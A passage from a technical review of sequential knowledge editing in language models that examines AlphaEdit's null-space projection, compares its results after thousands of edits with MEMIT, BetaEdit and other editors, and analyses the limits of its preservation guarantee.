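A null space with thousands of directions leaves most pairs of keys more room than this. But as noted for ROME, two edits about the same subject get practically the same key, and MEMIT-style editors compute keys in much the same way. If one earlier edit has the same key as the new one, the formula writes at most half of the new residual in each layer. With three such earlier edits, the limit is a quarter. So when someone repeatedly updates a fact about one person, such as their current job, AlphaEdit's protection of the previous answer would limit how much of the new one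 is written.

The penalty keeps W's output for an earlier edited fact close to what it was just before the new edit, which may differ from the earlier edit's target value. If the ridge term left that fact only partly written, later updates aren't designed to complete it. Small changes from later edits can also add up, because each update starts from the latest matrix.

Keeping track of the earlier keys takes little memory because the formula uses only the sum KpKpᵀ, which stays the same size however many facts it includes. The editor can add each batch's keys to the sum and then discard them. Rebuilding P after each batch, as in Adam-NSCL, would give these keys hard protection, but each protected key would remove a direction that later edits could have used, unless it lay within the span of those already protected.

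Suresh and Hariharan point out that the editor computes the null space only once, from the fixed sample K0, so the proof doesn't cover how the method behaves as Kp grows over many rounds of editing.

### Settings in the paper and in practice

Fang and colleagues edit layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, 3 to 8 of GPT-J and 4 to 8 of LLaMA-3 8B. In their standard series, they edit 2,000 facts in batches of 100. They also list a λ of 20,000 for GPT-2 XL and 15,000 for the other two models. This λ is the original symbol for MEMIT's covariance weight μ, which does not appear in AlphaEdit's closed form.

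The ridge strength actually used is less clear. The formula in the main text adds an identity matrix, which means a strength of 1, although an appendix allows any positive coefficient. Yang and colleagues also give 1 as the published value, but some later papers report a default of 10. The threshold is 0.01 in the original paper and 0.02 in some later accounts. The README in Fang and colleagues' released code refers to a settings file without giving either number.

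The effect of a tenfold difference in ridge strength on a real model depends on how long the model's projected keys are. In the worked example, raising λ from 1 to 10 reduces the share written from 26% to 3.5%. For a projected key of length 10, the share would fall only from 99% to 91%.

Suresh and Hariharan ran the official code with its released settings and obtained editing scores close to the published ones on all three original models. If those settings don't match the printed formula, an independent implementation that follows the formula might behave differently.

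The effect of the threshold depends more on the scale of the matrix than on the choice between 0.01 and 0.02. The paper defines P through the sum K0K0ᵀ, while the released code uses a precomputed covariance matrix, which in MEMIT is an average over the keys. The sum and the average have the same null space, but with 100,000 keys the eigenvalues of the sum are 100,000 times larger, so a cutoff of 0.01 on the average corresponds to 1,000 on the sum. Applying a cutoff of 0.01 to the sum would remove many more directions from the update, possibly including those needed to store the new facts.

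## How many edits can a model take under these constraints?

A model can take a series of edits if it gives the new answers for the latest edits, still gives them for early edits, and keeps its ability at unrelated tasks. It can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the number of edits it can take depends on which test is used and what score counts as a pass.

Most papers test the final model on the whole series at once, so their efficacy scores combine the first two tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated them for MEMIT. They wrote 100 answers into LLaMA-3 8B in five batches of 20 and retested all the earlier batches after each new one. The model learned the first batch well but forgot much of it as more batches followed, and it learned each later batch less well even before any forgetting. A low final score can therefore reflect edits that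 failed at first or edits that were later lost.

### AlphaEdit's results at 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues drew 2,000 random facts and wrote them in batches of 100, which makes 20 updates to each edited matrix. These are their results for LLaMA-3 8B. The first three scores come from CounterFact and the last two from ZsRE:

| Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Fluency | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE specificity |
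|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.85 | 89.48 | 635 | 36.99 | 31.89 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.33 | 46.63 | 234 | 30.48 | 15.49 |
| ROME | 64.40 | 49.44 | 449 | 2.01 | 0.69 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 | 51.56 | 437 | 34.62 | 18.49 |
| PRUNE | 68.25 | 49.82 | 418 | 24.77 | 20.69 |
| RECT | 66.05 | 61.41 | 527 | 86.05 | 31.67 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 67.88 | 622 | 94.47 | 32.55 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT and PRUNE score near the chance level of 50 in efficacy and specificity. RECT did much better on ZsRE than on CounterFact, so whether it remained effective after 2,000 edits depends on the dataset.

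AlphaEdit clearly did best, but its specificity on CounterFact was 21.6 points lower than before editing. The edited model preferred the wrong object for roughly a third of the prompts about neighbouring subjects, compared with a tenth before. The projection protects the preserved keys, which may not include those of neighbouring subjects. ZsRE's less sensitive specificity score doesn't show this loss.

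AlphaEdit's lead was much smaller on the older models. These are the CounterFact efficacy scores from the same experiment:

| Model | MEMIT | PRUNE | RECT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.70 | 82.05 | 92.15 | 99.50 |
| GPT-J | 98.55 | 86.15 | 98.80 | 99.75 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 65.65 | 68.25 | 66.05 | 98.90 |

The paper reports a 32.85% gain in efficacy for AlphaEdit over the best baseline on LLaMA-3. That figure is AlphaEdit's lead over RECT in percentage points, but two other baselines were closer. PRUNE was 30.65 points behind and fine-tuning only 15.57, although the fine-tuned model's fluency score suggests that it mostly repeated itself.

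The PRUNE scores need some caution because its code wasn't public, so Fang and colleagues wrote their own version from the description. They say they set PRUNE's threshold to e, but the original method gives e as a possible base for the logarithm. This may only be loose wording, but it could also mean that their version compresses updates far more than PRUNE should. On GPT-J, their version scored 0.15 for ZsRE efficacy, compared with 94.91 for MEMIT.

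Fang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3's general ability on six tasks: MMLU and five tests of sentiment, paraphrase, grammar and inference. The scores stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but were approaching zero by 2,000 with the other editors. Halving the batch size to 50 gave a similar result. These scores appear only in charts, so small losses would be hard to see.

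Sample texts from GPT-2 XL illustrate these differences. One edit changed the location of Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. When asked how to get there, the model edited with MEMIT produced strings of words such as "Mediterranean" and "Marine", while the model edited with RECT repeated "Romania to Romania". The model edited with AlphaEdit wrote complete sentences about Romania, but named the Italian city of Bari as its capital.

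Fang and colleagues also added the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT. On average, editing performance improved by 28.24% and general ability by 42.65%. These gains are relative to each editor's score without the projection, so an editor that had nearly collapsed could improve a lot in percentage terms. They then grouped CounterFact facts by topic, such as language, and averaged efficacy and generalization within each group. With the projection, the editors scored above 90% even on the harder topics.

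AlphaEdit did less well in two other comparisons in the paper. On phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, its efficacy was only 70.79, though still higher than that of MEMIT and RECT. On LLaMA-3, GRACE, a method that stores edits in an added module, had higher specificity than AlphaEdit (72.23 versus 67.88). But GRACE's generalization was only 50.14, so it protected other facts partly by not applying the edits to rephrased prompts.

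### The reproduction at 2,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan repeated the 2,000-edit experiment on all three models with the official code. For Llama-3 8B on CounterFact, they measured 99.25 for efficacy, 93.40 for generalization and 68.96 for specificity, all within about a point of the published values. Results for the other models were similarly close, and the largest difference on ZsRE was about two points. The original editing scores, including the loss of specificity, are therefore reproducible.

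The scores for generated text did not match. Each cell gives the published score after editing, then the reproduced scores before and after editing:

| Model | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 622; 569 → 569 | 32.4; 3.6 → 3.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 598; 526 → 547 | 39.4; 2.9 → 2.6 |
| GPT-J | 619; 515 → 522 | 42.1; 14.9 → 15.4 |

Suresh and Hariharan found that the models wrote incoherent text. They suspect the cause is a function in the released code that generates text for several prompts at once, starting from the length of the shortest prompt. For longer prompts, this may misalign the stored intermediate results that the model needs to continue.

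The table supports this explanation, because the unedited models score as low as the edited ones. But when Suresh and Hariharan switched to a standard function and ran each prompt separately, the unedited models seemed to recover, while the edited models still wrote incoherent text and had low consistency. This suggests that editing did damage that the efficacy, generalization and specificity metrics don't detect. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell how much of the problem came from the code and how much from the edits.

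### Beyond 3,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan then extended the series to 10,000 edits and added Llama-3.2 3B. Each cell gives efficacy and specificity on CounterFact:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 7.80, 89.48 | 99.25, 68.96 | 49.02, 49.49 | 69.35, 52.86 |
| GPT-J | 15.70, 83.41 | 99.80, 75.70 | 48.28, 51.41 | 97.83, 62.18 |
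| GPT-2 XL | 22.10, 78.05 | 99.50, 66.05 | 49.22, 51.31 | 48.48, 51.84 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 11.20, 87.14 | 97.45, 66.46 | 48.24, 46.72 | 47.51, 44.86 |

All four models were at chance level after 5,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered almost completely and Llama-3 8B had recovered partly. Another 5,000 edits should not repair a collapsed model, and Suresh and Hariharan say that GPT-J's recovery may be an artifact of the evaluation.

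Their own tests of general ability, run after every 1,000 edits, make an artifact more likely. These are F1 scores for Llama-3 8B, where 1 is perfect. Besides MMLU, sentiment and the yes/no questions of BoolQ, they include XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound unsafe:

| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
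| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

At 5,000 edits, Llama-3 8B chose between the true and the edited object at random, but it kept most of its MMLU score and its full XSTest score. Between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, its efficacy rose by 20 points while its general ability collapsed. These results are hard to explain if they came from the same set of weights. GPT-J's general ability shows no matching dip either, with a sentiment score of 0.77 at both 4,000 and 5,000 edits. The CounterFact scores at 5,000 may therefore come from a faulty run or evaluation. If so, the remaining scores show GPT-J keeping its edits through 10,000 and Llama-3 8B losing many of its edits somewhere after 2,000.

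The general-ability scores are a better guide to when Llama-3 8B fails. MMLU held up through 3,000 edits, which agrees with the original paper, then fell slowly until 5,000 and quickly after that. Between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, the other two tests showed what Suresh and Hariharan call a sharp decline, with BoolQ falling from 0.61 to 0.15 and XSTest from 0.84 to 0.33.

GPT-2 XL scored 0.33 on XSTest from 1,000 edits onwards. A model that always gives the same answer on a test with two equally common answers has an average F1 of 0.33. GPT-2 XL had therefore probably stopped telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and either refused them all or answered them all, although Suresh and Hariharan call its score stable.

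Llama-3.2 3B is the clearest example of a model that passes the editing tests but loses general ability, a failure that checking only the edited facts would miss. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after the first 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000. After 2,000 edits, its BoolQ score had also fallen from 0.58 to 0.07, while its efficacy was 97.45.

### Newer model families

Suresh and Hariharan also made 2,000 edits to several newer models. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.80 on CounterFact and 96.81 on ZsRE. Specificity on CounterFact fell by four points, from 84.01 to 79.97, a smaller loss than on any of the original models. Llama-3.2 1B had an efficacy of 91.70 on CounterFact and 88.04 on ZsRE, but lost 25 points of specificity.

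AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2:

| Model | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.35 → 48.85 | 54.46 → 49.70 | 2.15 → 0.00 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12.80 → 45.25 | 86.08 → 55.24 | 10.85 → 0.43 |

The CounterFact test hardly works on Phi-3 even before editing. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the unedited model gave Paris a probability of 0.00014 and Berlin 0.00017. Comparing probabilities this small gives a nearly random result, though Phi-3 writes fluent and correct text when generating freely. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the method for choosing where to edit gives wrong results on Phi-3 because the model merges several attention matrices into one. They didn't test this, and the output matrix that AlphaEdit changes is separate in Phi-3 as well.

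A measurement error caused part of Gemma-2's initial failure. Its tokenizer puts a start-of-text marker before every string, so the evaluation scored the marker instead of the answer. With this corrected, the unedited model gave Paris a probability of 0.20 and Berlin 0.0001, but the edits still failed.

Suresh and Hariharan attribute the remaining failure to a step in Gemma-2 that rescales the feed-forward output before it is added to the hidden state. AlphaEdit calculates its edits as if a change in that output reached the hidden state at full size. The rescaling could explain why edits fail to add new facts, but not why old facts are lost, because an unchanged output is still unchanged after rescaling. They chose which layers to edit by a rule of thumb, at 15% to 30% of the model's depth, and poorly chosen layers or settings could also contribute. They tested no other editor on these models,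 so the failures may not be specific to AlphaEdit.

### A comparison at 10,000 single edits

All of these long series wrote 100 facts at a time. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, wrote one fact at a time instead, and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top answer. BetaEdit is their own method, a variant of AlphaEdit that also penalizes changes to preserved values. These are the CounterFact efficacy scores after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits:

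| Method | LLaMA-3 8B | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 48.0, 0, 0 | 45.0, 0, 0 | 43.6, 0, 0 |
| RLEdit | 80.0, 0, 0 | 80.0, 0, 0 | 76.5, 0, 0 |
| RECT | 84.0, 0, 0 | 82.0, 0, 0 | 80.4, 0, 0 |
| PRUNE | 88.0, 0, 0 | 87.0, 0, 0 | 85.0, 0, 0 |
| AdaEdit | 90.0, 0, 0 | 89.0, 0, 0 | 88.4, 0, 0 |
| EMMET | 98.5, 0, 0 | 98.8, 0, 0 | 98.5, 0, 0 |
| PMET | 98.8, 82.0, 0 | 98.5, 85.0, 30.0 | 98.8, 82.0, 0 |
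| MEMIT | 99.3, 87.1, 0 | 97.8, 74.5, 27.2 | 97.0, 85.3, 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3, 0, 0 | 98.9, 95.9, 82.6 | 98.5, 0, 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8, 89.0, 73.2 | 98.8, 96.6, 86.0 | 98.0, 90.3, 78.5 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, RLEdit trains an auxiliary network to propose weight changes, and PMET is a variant of MEMIT. AdaEdit, RECT and SimIE adjust each update after an editor has computed it. SimIE scored about 96 on LLaMA-3 and GPT-J after 300 edits but zero after 5,000.

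ZsRE was easier. The first five methods in the table again scored zero at 5,000 edits on all three models, but the others lasted longer:

| Method | LLaMA-3 8B | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 98.5, 0, 0 | 98.0, 94.3, 87.5 | 98.5, 0, 0 |
| PMET | 98.8, 91.0, 80.1 | 98.0, 89.0, 0 | 98.6, 88.2, 0 |
| MEMIT | 98.5, 97.0, 93.2 | 96.5, 95.0, 0 | 96.5, 95.5, 90.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.0, 84.2, 0 | 98.0, 96.5, 88.3 | 97.9, 89.1, 0 |
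| BetaEdit | 98.0, 97.4, 96.6 | 97.5, 98.9, 92.5 | 97.5, 96.7, 92.1 |

On LLaMA-3 and Qwen3, MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on both datasets, the reverse of the order in the AlphaEdit paper. This is probably because Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT a penalty on changes to the previously edited keys Kp, which AlphaEdit already has. Fang and colleagues include the same term in their formula for MEMIT, but in their experiments MEMIT was near collapse on LLaMA-3 after 2,000 edits. Either they ran it without the term, or some other setting differed.

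RECT and PRUNE had no such penalty in this comparison. Both scored zero at 5,000 edits, which shows that trimming or compressing updates isn't enough by itself. The comparison doesn't show how well either method would work with protection for earlier edits. Liu and colleagues also report no scores between 300 and 5,000 edits, so it's unclear after how many edits these methods failed.

AlphaEdit lasted longest on GPT-J in both studies. After 10,000 single edits, 82.6% of the edits were still the model's top answers, and Suresh and Hariharan measured an efficacy of 97.83 after 10,000 batched edits. These results make it more plausible that the bad score in the reproduction is the one at 5,000 edits. But GPT-J is a weak test of whether editing preserves general ability, because its MMLU score in the BetaEdit paper is about 25, roughly what guessing among four options would give. LLaMA-3 is more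 informative. With BetaEdit, it still scored 57.4 on MMLU after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 10 for models that had collapsed.

Even with BetaEdit, the method that kept working through the whole series of edits, the models lost knowledge about neighbouring subjects. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, LLaMA-3 gave the correct top answer for 10.2% of prompts about these subjects, compared with 21.8% before editing. On Qwen3, the figure fell from 14.0% to 3.8%.

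### Other abilities and other kinds of facts

*Moir* (2026) reports tests of AlphaEdit with a threshold τ tuned for each model. Each series had 100 to 5,000 edits, and separate experiments wrote 5,000 to 20,000 facts as a batch. The general-ability tests covered MMLU, mathematics, commonsense, science and programming. Llama-3 and OLMo-2 stayed stable throughout.

On Qwen3, the usual preserved keys from Wikipedia gave a combined score of about 0.20, and mathematics and programming fell to near zero. The paper's alternative to the Wikipedia statistics gave a combined score of about 0.60. The gap was about the same at every edit count, so most of the damage must have come early. For this model, the choice of preserved text mattered more than the number of edits. Testing only factual questions could miss the loss of mathematics and programming.

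Longer facts can greatly lower the limit. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) studies medical edits ranging from short answers to long explanations. The model scored 60.7 on MMLU before editing and between 58.1 and 60.0 after 50 edits with AlphaEdit, depending on the type of content. Short answers did the least harm. After 50 MEMIT edits with long content, the model scored about 25, which is chance level. In every condition with 50 AlphaEdit edits, scores fell more on medical questions than on others. For one group of long explanations, they fell 3.0 points on medical questions and 1.2 on the others. One would expect this pattern if the edits interfere with knowledge in the same field.

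Fifty edits are far fewer than the thousands of short facts that MEMIT can edit on some models. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports a similar pattern for ordinary short facts. Models edited with AlphaEdit kept their general ability longer than those edited with the other methods tested, but eventually lost it too.

### Tests in which the model answers freely

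The usual scores only compare probabilities or check a few tokens, but a user reads whatever the model writes. To examine how much this matters, Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, edited in the correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and asked the questions again.

Many earlier evaluations use "teacher forcing", which gives the model the correct beginning of the answer before scoring the next token. A model that gets the first token wrong can therefore still score well on the rest. These evaluations also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues instead let the model generate an answer until it stopped, and had another language model judge the result.

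With a single edit per test, average success fell from about 96% under the usual scoring to 38.5% on LLaMA-2 7B. The cutoff hid many of the errors. When LLaMA-3 8B was given the question on its own, MEMIT's success rate was 88.6% with the cutoff and 46.1% without it. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, but then kept repeating his name. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with April 1st, but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

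Yang and colleagues then wrote 1,000 answers into the models one at a time. Average success over all methods and models was about 9%, mostly because of one form of fine-tuning, which averaged 40.5%. MEMIT scored zero on LLaMA-3, but the stricter test wasn't the cause, since it also scored zero under the usual scoring. MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 answers in one batch, but still got less than 30% right.

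These experiments show that an edited model can score near 99 on efficacy while giving usable answers at a much lower rate, even after one edit. They don't include RECT, PRUNE or AlphaEdit, but the incoherent text in the AlphaEdit reproduction is a reason to take this gap seriously for that method.

### Why the counts can't be ranked

The main results, together with some from earlier sections, look like this:

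| Source | Edits | Batch size | Model | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 500 | 1 | GPT-2 XL | CounterFact, new object beats old | PRUNE 56.8 applied once, 84.6 applied repeatedly |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | LLaMA-3 8B | Free answers | MEMIT 0 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 | 100 | LLaMA-3 8B | CounterFact, new object beats old | AlphaEdit 98.9, PRUNE 68.3, RECT 66.1, MEMIT 65.7 |
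| Fang and colleagues | 3,000 | 100 | LLaMA-3 8B | Six general tasks | AlphaEdit at its original level |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 2,000 | 100 | Llama-3.2 3B | MMLU | AlphaEdit 0.54 → 0.09 |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 10,000 | 100 | Llama-3 8B | MMLU | AlphaEdit 0.61 → 0.11 |
| Liu and colleagues, *BetaEdit* | 5,000 | 1 | LLaMA-3 8B | CounterFact, top answer | MEMIT 87.1, AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE 0 |
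| Liu and colleagues, *BetaEdit* | 10,000 | 1 | GPT-J | CounterFact, top answer | AlphaEdit 82.6, MEMIT 27.2 |
| Liu, Gu and colleagues, SPHERE | 15,000 | 100 | LLaMA-3 8B | ZsRE, top answer | AlphaEdit 86.6 |
| Liu, Gu and colleagues, SPHERE | 15,000 | 100 | LLaMA-3 8B | CounterFact, top answer | AlphaEdit 4.4 |

The table's figures for AlphaEdit, 15,000 edits in one study and fewer than 5,000 in another, aren't directly comparable because the first study made edits in batches of 100 and the second made them one at a time. In batches of 100, 15,000 edits update each matrix only 150 times, while 5,000 single edits update it 5,000 times. Editing in sequence is harder than editing in a batch, which may explain why AlphaEdit still scored 86.6 on ZsRE after 15,000 batched edits but zero after 10,000 single edits. The models also differed, since the BetaEdit experiments used a version of LLaMA-3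 trained to follow instructions.

The scores also have different floors, so a 49 in a paper that compares two objects and a 0 in one that requires the target object to be the model's top answer can reflect the same collapse. Scores also depend on the dataset. After 5,000 edits to LLaMA-3, made one at a time, AlphaEdit scored 84.2 on ZsRE and 0 on CounterFact under the same scoring rule.

Methods with the same name can also differ between papers. "MEMIT" may or may not protect earlier edits, PRUNE may be a reimplementation, and *Moir* tuned AlphaEdit's threshold for each model. Rankings within one paper avoid some of these problems, but they can still depend on how carefully each baseline was set up.

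Two groups that used AlphaEdit to edit LLaMA-3 8B in batches of 100 found no large loss of general ability up to 3,000 short edits, and one of them found a steep decline between 5,000 and 7,000. This is the best-supported range, but it probably doesn't apply to other settings. Llama-3.2 3B had lost most of its MMLU score after 1,000 edits. The AlphaEdit paper's main comparison, the reproduction and the BetaEdit experiments included no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them whether larger models would tolerate more edits or fewer.

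## What does the null-space guarantee assume?

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers one matrix, W, and one set of inputs, the preserved keys K0. If the projector P maps every preserved key to zero (PK0 = 0), then W + ΔP returns the same values for those keys as W, whatever Δ is. The same holds for any weighted sum of preserved keys, because P maps those to zero too.

The proof covers only one matrix's outputs for keys in the span of the sample. In their abstract, Fang and colleagues describe the result more broadly, as a proof that the edited model's output stays the same for questions about preserved knowledge. Extending the result to the whole model's output requires several more assumptions. Whether that output should stay the same is a separate question.

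### An exact null space leaves no room for edits

P can remove every preserved key and still allow edits only if some direction is orthogonal to all the keys. The sample has 100,000 keys, and each key in LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 entries, so the keys can span the whole space. In the BetaEdit paper, Liu and colleagues say that K0K0ᵀ is typically full rank, so all its eigenvalues are positive. In that case, only the zero vector is orthogonal to every preserved key, so an exact P would be the zero matrix and AlphaEdit could not make any edits.

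In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) agree that the singular values are rarely exactly zero, but also call the matrix of accumulated keys rank-deficient. Both descriptions can be right, because rounding errors on a computer can make the smallest eigenvalues, which are positive in exact arithmetic, impossible to tell from zero.

In practice AlphaEdit keeps every direction with an eigenvalue below the threshold τ, and this replaces the guarantee with a bound. Let uᵢ be the directions that P keeps and θᵢ their eigenvalues. Because eigenvectors of K0K0ᵀ don't mix, the total squared change in the preserved values is a simple sum:

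‖ΔPK0‖² = Σ θᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖² ≤ τ Σ ‖Δuᵢ‖² = τ‖ΔP‖²

The toy keys from the first section show that the bound can be tight. The faint key (0, 0, 0.1) gave the third axis an eigenvalue of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.02 would treat that axis as empty. An update (0, 0, c) then shifts the faint key's value by 0.1c, which is small if c is 1 but reaches 5 if c is 50.

If the matrix is an average over N keys, as in MEMIT's statistics, the same derivation bounds the average squared change per key by τ‖ΔP‖² and the total by Nτ‖ΔP‖². With a threshold τ of 0.01, the root-mean-square change is at most a tenth of ‖ΔP‖. The bound on the average still allows nearly all of the change to fall on one rare key.

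A low threshold for each direction also doesn't guarantee that the part of a key left after projection is small. The average squared length of Pk over the preserved keys is the sum of all the eigenvalues that P keeps. In the FisherEdit experiments, only a few dozen directions of LLaMA-3 8B were above the default threshold, so P keeps more than 14,000. If all of their eigenvalues were close to 0.01, a typical preserved key would have a length of about 12 after projection. The actual length is probably lower, since many eigenvalues may be far below the threshold.

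Every update passes through the same P, so over a series of edits the bound applies to the sum of the updates. Suppose each update has a norm of 1 and the threshold on the averaged matrix is 0.01. The root-mean-square shift is then at most 0.1 after one edit. After 2,000 edits, the upper bound is about 4.5 if the updates are all at right angles to each other, and 200 if they all point the same way. The bound therefore allows substantial damage after a long series of edits, but it doesn't show that such damage occurs.

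### Leakage over 2,000 edits

Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 8B and measured what they call knowledge leakage, ‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖, where Δ is the summed update. They tested AlphaEdit with and without the penalty on changes to previously edited keys. In both versions, leakage was present from the start, grew as edits accumulated, and often exceeded MEMIT's. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

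For a single update, the formulas predict that AlphaEdit, which is built to prevent leakage, leaks more than MEMIT, which only discourages it. MEMIT minimizes the fitting error on the new facts plus a multiple of the squared leakage, so no other update can fit those facts equally well and leak less. On its first batch, AlphaEdit can therefore leak less than MEMIT only by fitting the new facts less well.

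The loss comes from directions whose eigenvalues are just below the threshold. Suppose a new key is (1, 1), the two axes have average eigenvalues of 0.015 and 0.0001, and the edit should raise the value by 1. With a threshold of 0.02, AlphaEdit treats both axes as part of the null space and ignores the 150-fold difference between their eigenvalues. Without a ridge term, it writes (0.5, 0.5), which shifts preserved values by about 0.061 (root mean square). ROME's formula, which minimizes this shift for an exact fit, writes roughly (0.007, 0.993) and shifts them by 0.010.

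This argument covers one update to one matrix. Over a series of updates, the residuals differ between methods, and the updates can add up or cancel. Liu and colleagues assume that updates never conflict, meaning that the inner product of any two is zero or positive, and say that this ensures leakage never decreases. That condition alone isn't sufficient. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −0.9) have a positive inner product, but with eigenvalues of 0.001 and 0.004, adding the second update reduces the leakage from 0.071 to 0.064. The measured growth doesn't depend on this step.

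Whether leakage causes the later collapse is less certain. Liu and colleagues think it does. When they removed the penalty on leakage from BetaEdit, LLaMA-3 had collapsed by 5,000 edits. But such a penalty also restrains the size of the updates, so removing it doesn't isolate the effect of leakage.

### Knowledge outside the sample

The bound doesn't cover keys that the sample doesn't represent. K0 includes keys from every token in the Wikipedia sample, but the keys that matter most for factual recall are those at the last token of a subject. Common words therefore have a large influence on which directions exceed the threshold. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* uses a mean over about 400,000 tokens and a threshold of 0.02. If a subject's key had length 10 and shared its direction with no other key, the subject would have to appear 80 times in that text for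 AlphaEdit to protect its key.

Fang and colleagues tested how much the sample matters by shrinking it. These are the CounterFact scores for LLaMA-3 8B after 2,000 edits:

| Share of the sample used | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| 50% | 97.93 | 94.01 | 63.51 |
| 30% | 96.98 | 93.22 | 58.56 |
| 10% | 95.21 | 90.12 | 56.12 |

The edits still worked with a tenth of the sample, but LLaMA-3 lost almost 12 more points on neighbouring subjects. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL lost 7 to 8 points, though several of their scores at 20% and 10% agree to two decimals, which may be a copying error. Specificity on LLaMA-3 was still rising as the sample approached its full size, which suggests more text might help further.

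With the smallest sample, 10,000 keys of 14,336 entries each, LLaMA-3 would have a true null space of at least 4,336 dimensions. This is the only sample in the table for which an exact guarantee would leave room for edits, yet it gave the worst preservation. Having a true null space did not make up for the poor sample. However, if the code sums over keys instead of averaging, a smaller sample also lowers every eigenvalue, so more directions fall below the threshold, which could also explain the result.

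Projection can increase the change in the values of keys outside the sample, because it moves the update into directions the sample does not constrain. In the worked example for AlphaEdit, it nearly tripled the change for one unsampled key. Mathematical and programming ability may suffer this way, since Wikipedia contains little of either subject. In *Moir*, Qwen3 kept far more general ability with different preserved statistics, which fits this explanation.

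A null space computed from English text may not protect what the model knows in other languages. For the cross-lingual study, the researchers translated 1,134 English Wikipedia documents into German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, to keep the topics the same, and computed the key statistics for each language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the little-used directions of distant languages lay more than 75 degrees from the English ones. AlphaEdit writes in little-used directions, so an update that avoids the directions English text uses heavily could still act on directions that Hindi text uses heavily.

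Some of that angle may be noise, because small eigenvalues are hard to estimate and random subspaces in so many dimensions are often nearly at right angles. Comparing two halves of the English text would show how much. But German was closer to English than the other languages were, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

The study also measured how well English edits carried over to other languages. With AlphaEdit, CounterFact efficacy was 97.0 in English and 89.6 in German, but only 58.7 in Hindi, 57.9 in Chinese and 54.1 in Urdu. Low efficacy in Hindi does not necessarily mean that the edits do little harm there.

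The results for MEMIT make that less likely. The researchers edited 50 facts at a time in English and computed how strongly each edit acted on the translated key of every fact in the batch. They then divided the combined strength of the mismatched pairs by that of the matched pairs. This ratio was 4 to 5 for German and 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu. There are 49 times as many mismatched pairs as matched ones, so a ratio of 7 means that a typical mismatched pair is as strong as a typical matched one. In Hindi and Urdu, an English edit therefore typically acted on the wrong fact at least as strongly as on its own translation. These measurements show poor targeting among the edited facts, but harm to unrelated Hindi knowledge remains a conjecture.

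The guarantee also doesn't cover facts written by earlier edits, because AlphaEdit computes P only once. Lyu and colleagues tracked ‖PKp‖, the combined size of what remains of the previously edited keys after projection, over as many as 10,000 edits. It kept growing in every layer they plotted. They call this null-space drift, although the null space stays the same because P is fixed. The norm has to grow as Kp gains columns. The norm measures how much edited knowledge has to be protected by AlphaEdit's softer penalty instead.

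### From one edited layer to the next

The proof assumes that the preserved keys stay fixed. But AlphaEdit edits layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA-3 8B, and it computes each layer's preserved keys from the unedited model. Once layer 4 has changed, layer 5's keys may differ from the ones its projector was built to remove.

With exact projectors, the model's output on a text whose tokens are all in the sample is exactly the same as before editing. The edited layer 4 returns the old value at every token, so it passes on the old hidden states. The attention part of layer 5 then receives the same inputs as before, and the feed-forward part computes the same keys. The same argument applies to each layer up to layer 8, and the editor doesn't change any later weights. This conclusion follows from the one-matrix theorem but is stronger.

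It needs every token, however, because attention in layer 5 draws on all earlier positions. Suppose a passage mentions Percy Snow, whose position an edit has changed, before it states a preserved fact. Layer 4 now returns a different value at his name, as intended. Attention can carry that difference to a later token, whose key in layer 5 becomes k + δ instead of k. Even if P removes k exactly, the edited matrix returns

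(W + ΔP)(k + δ) = Wk + Wδ + ΔPδ

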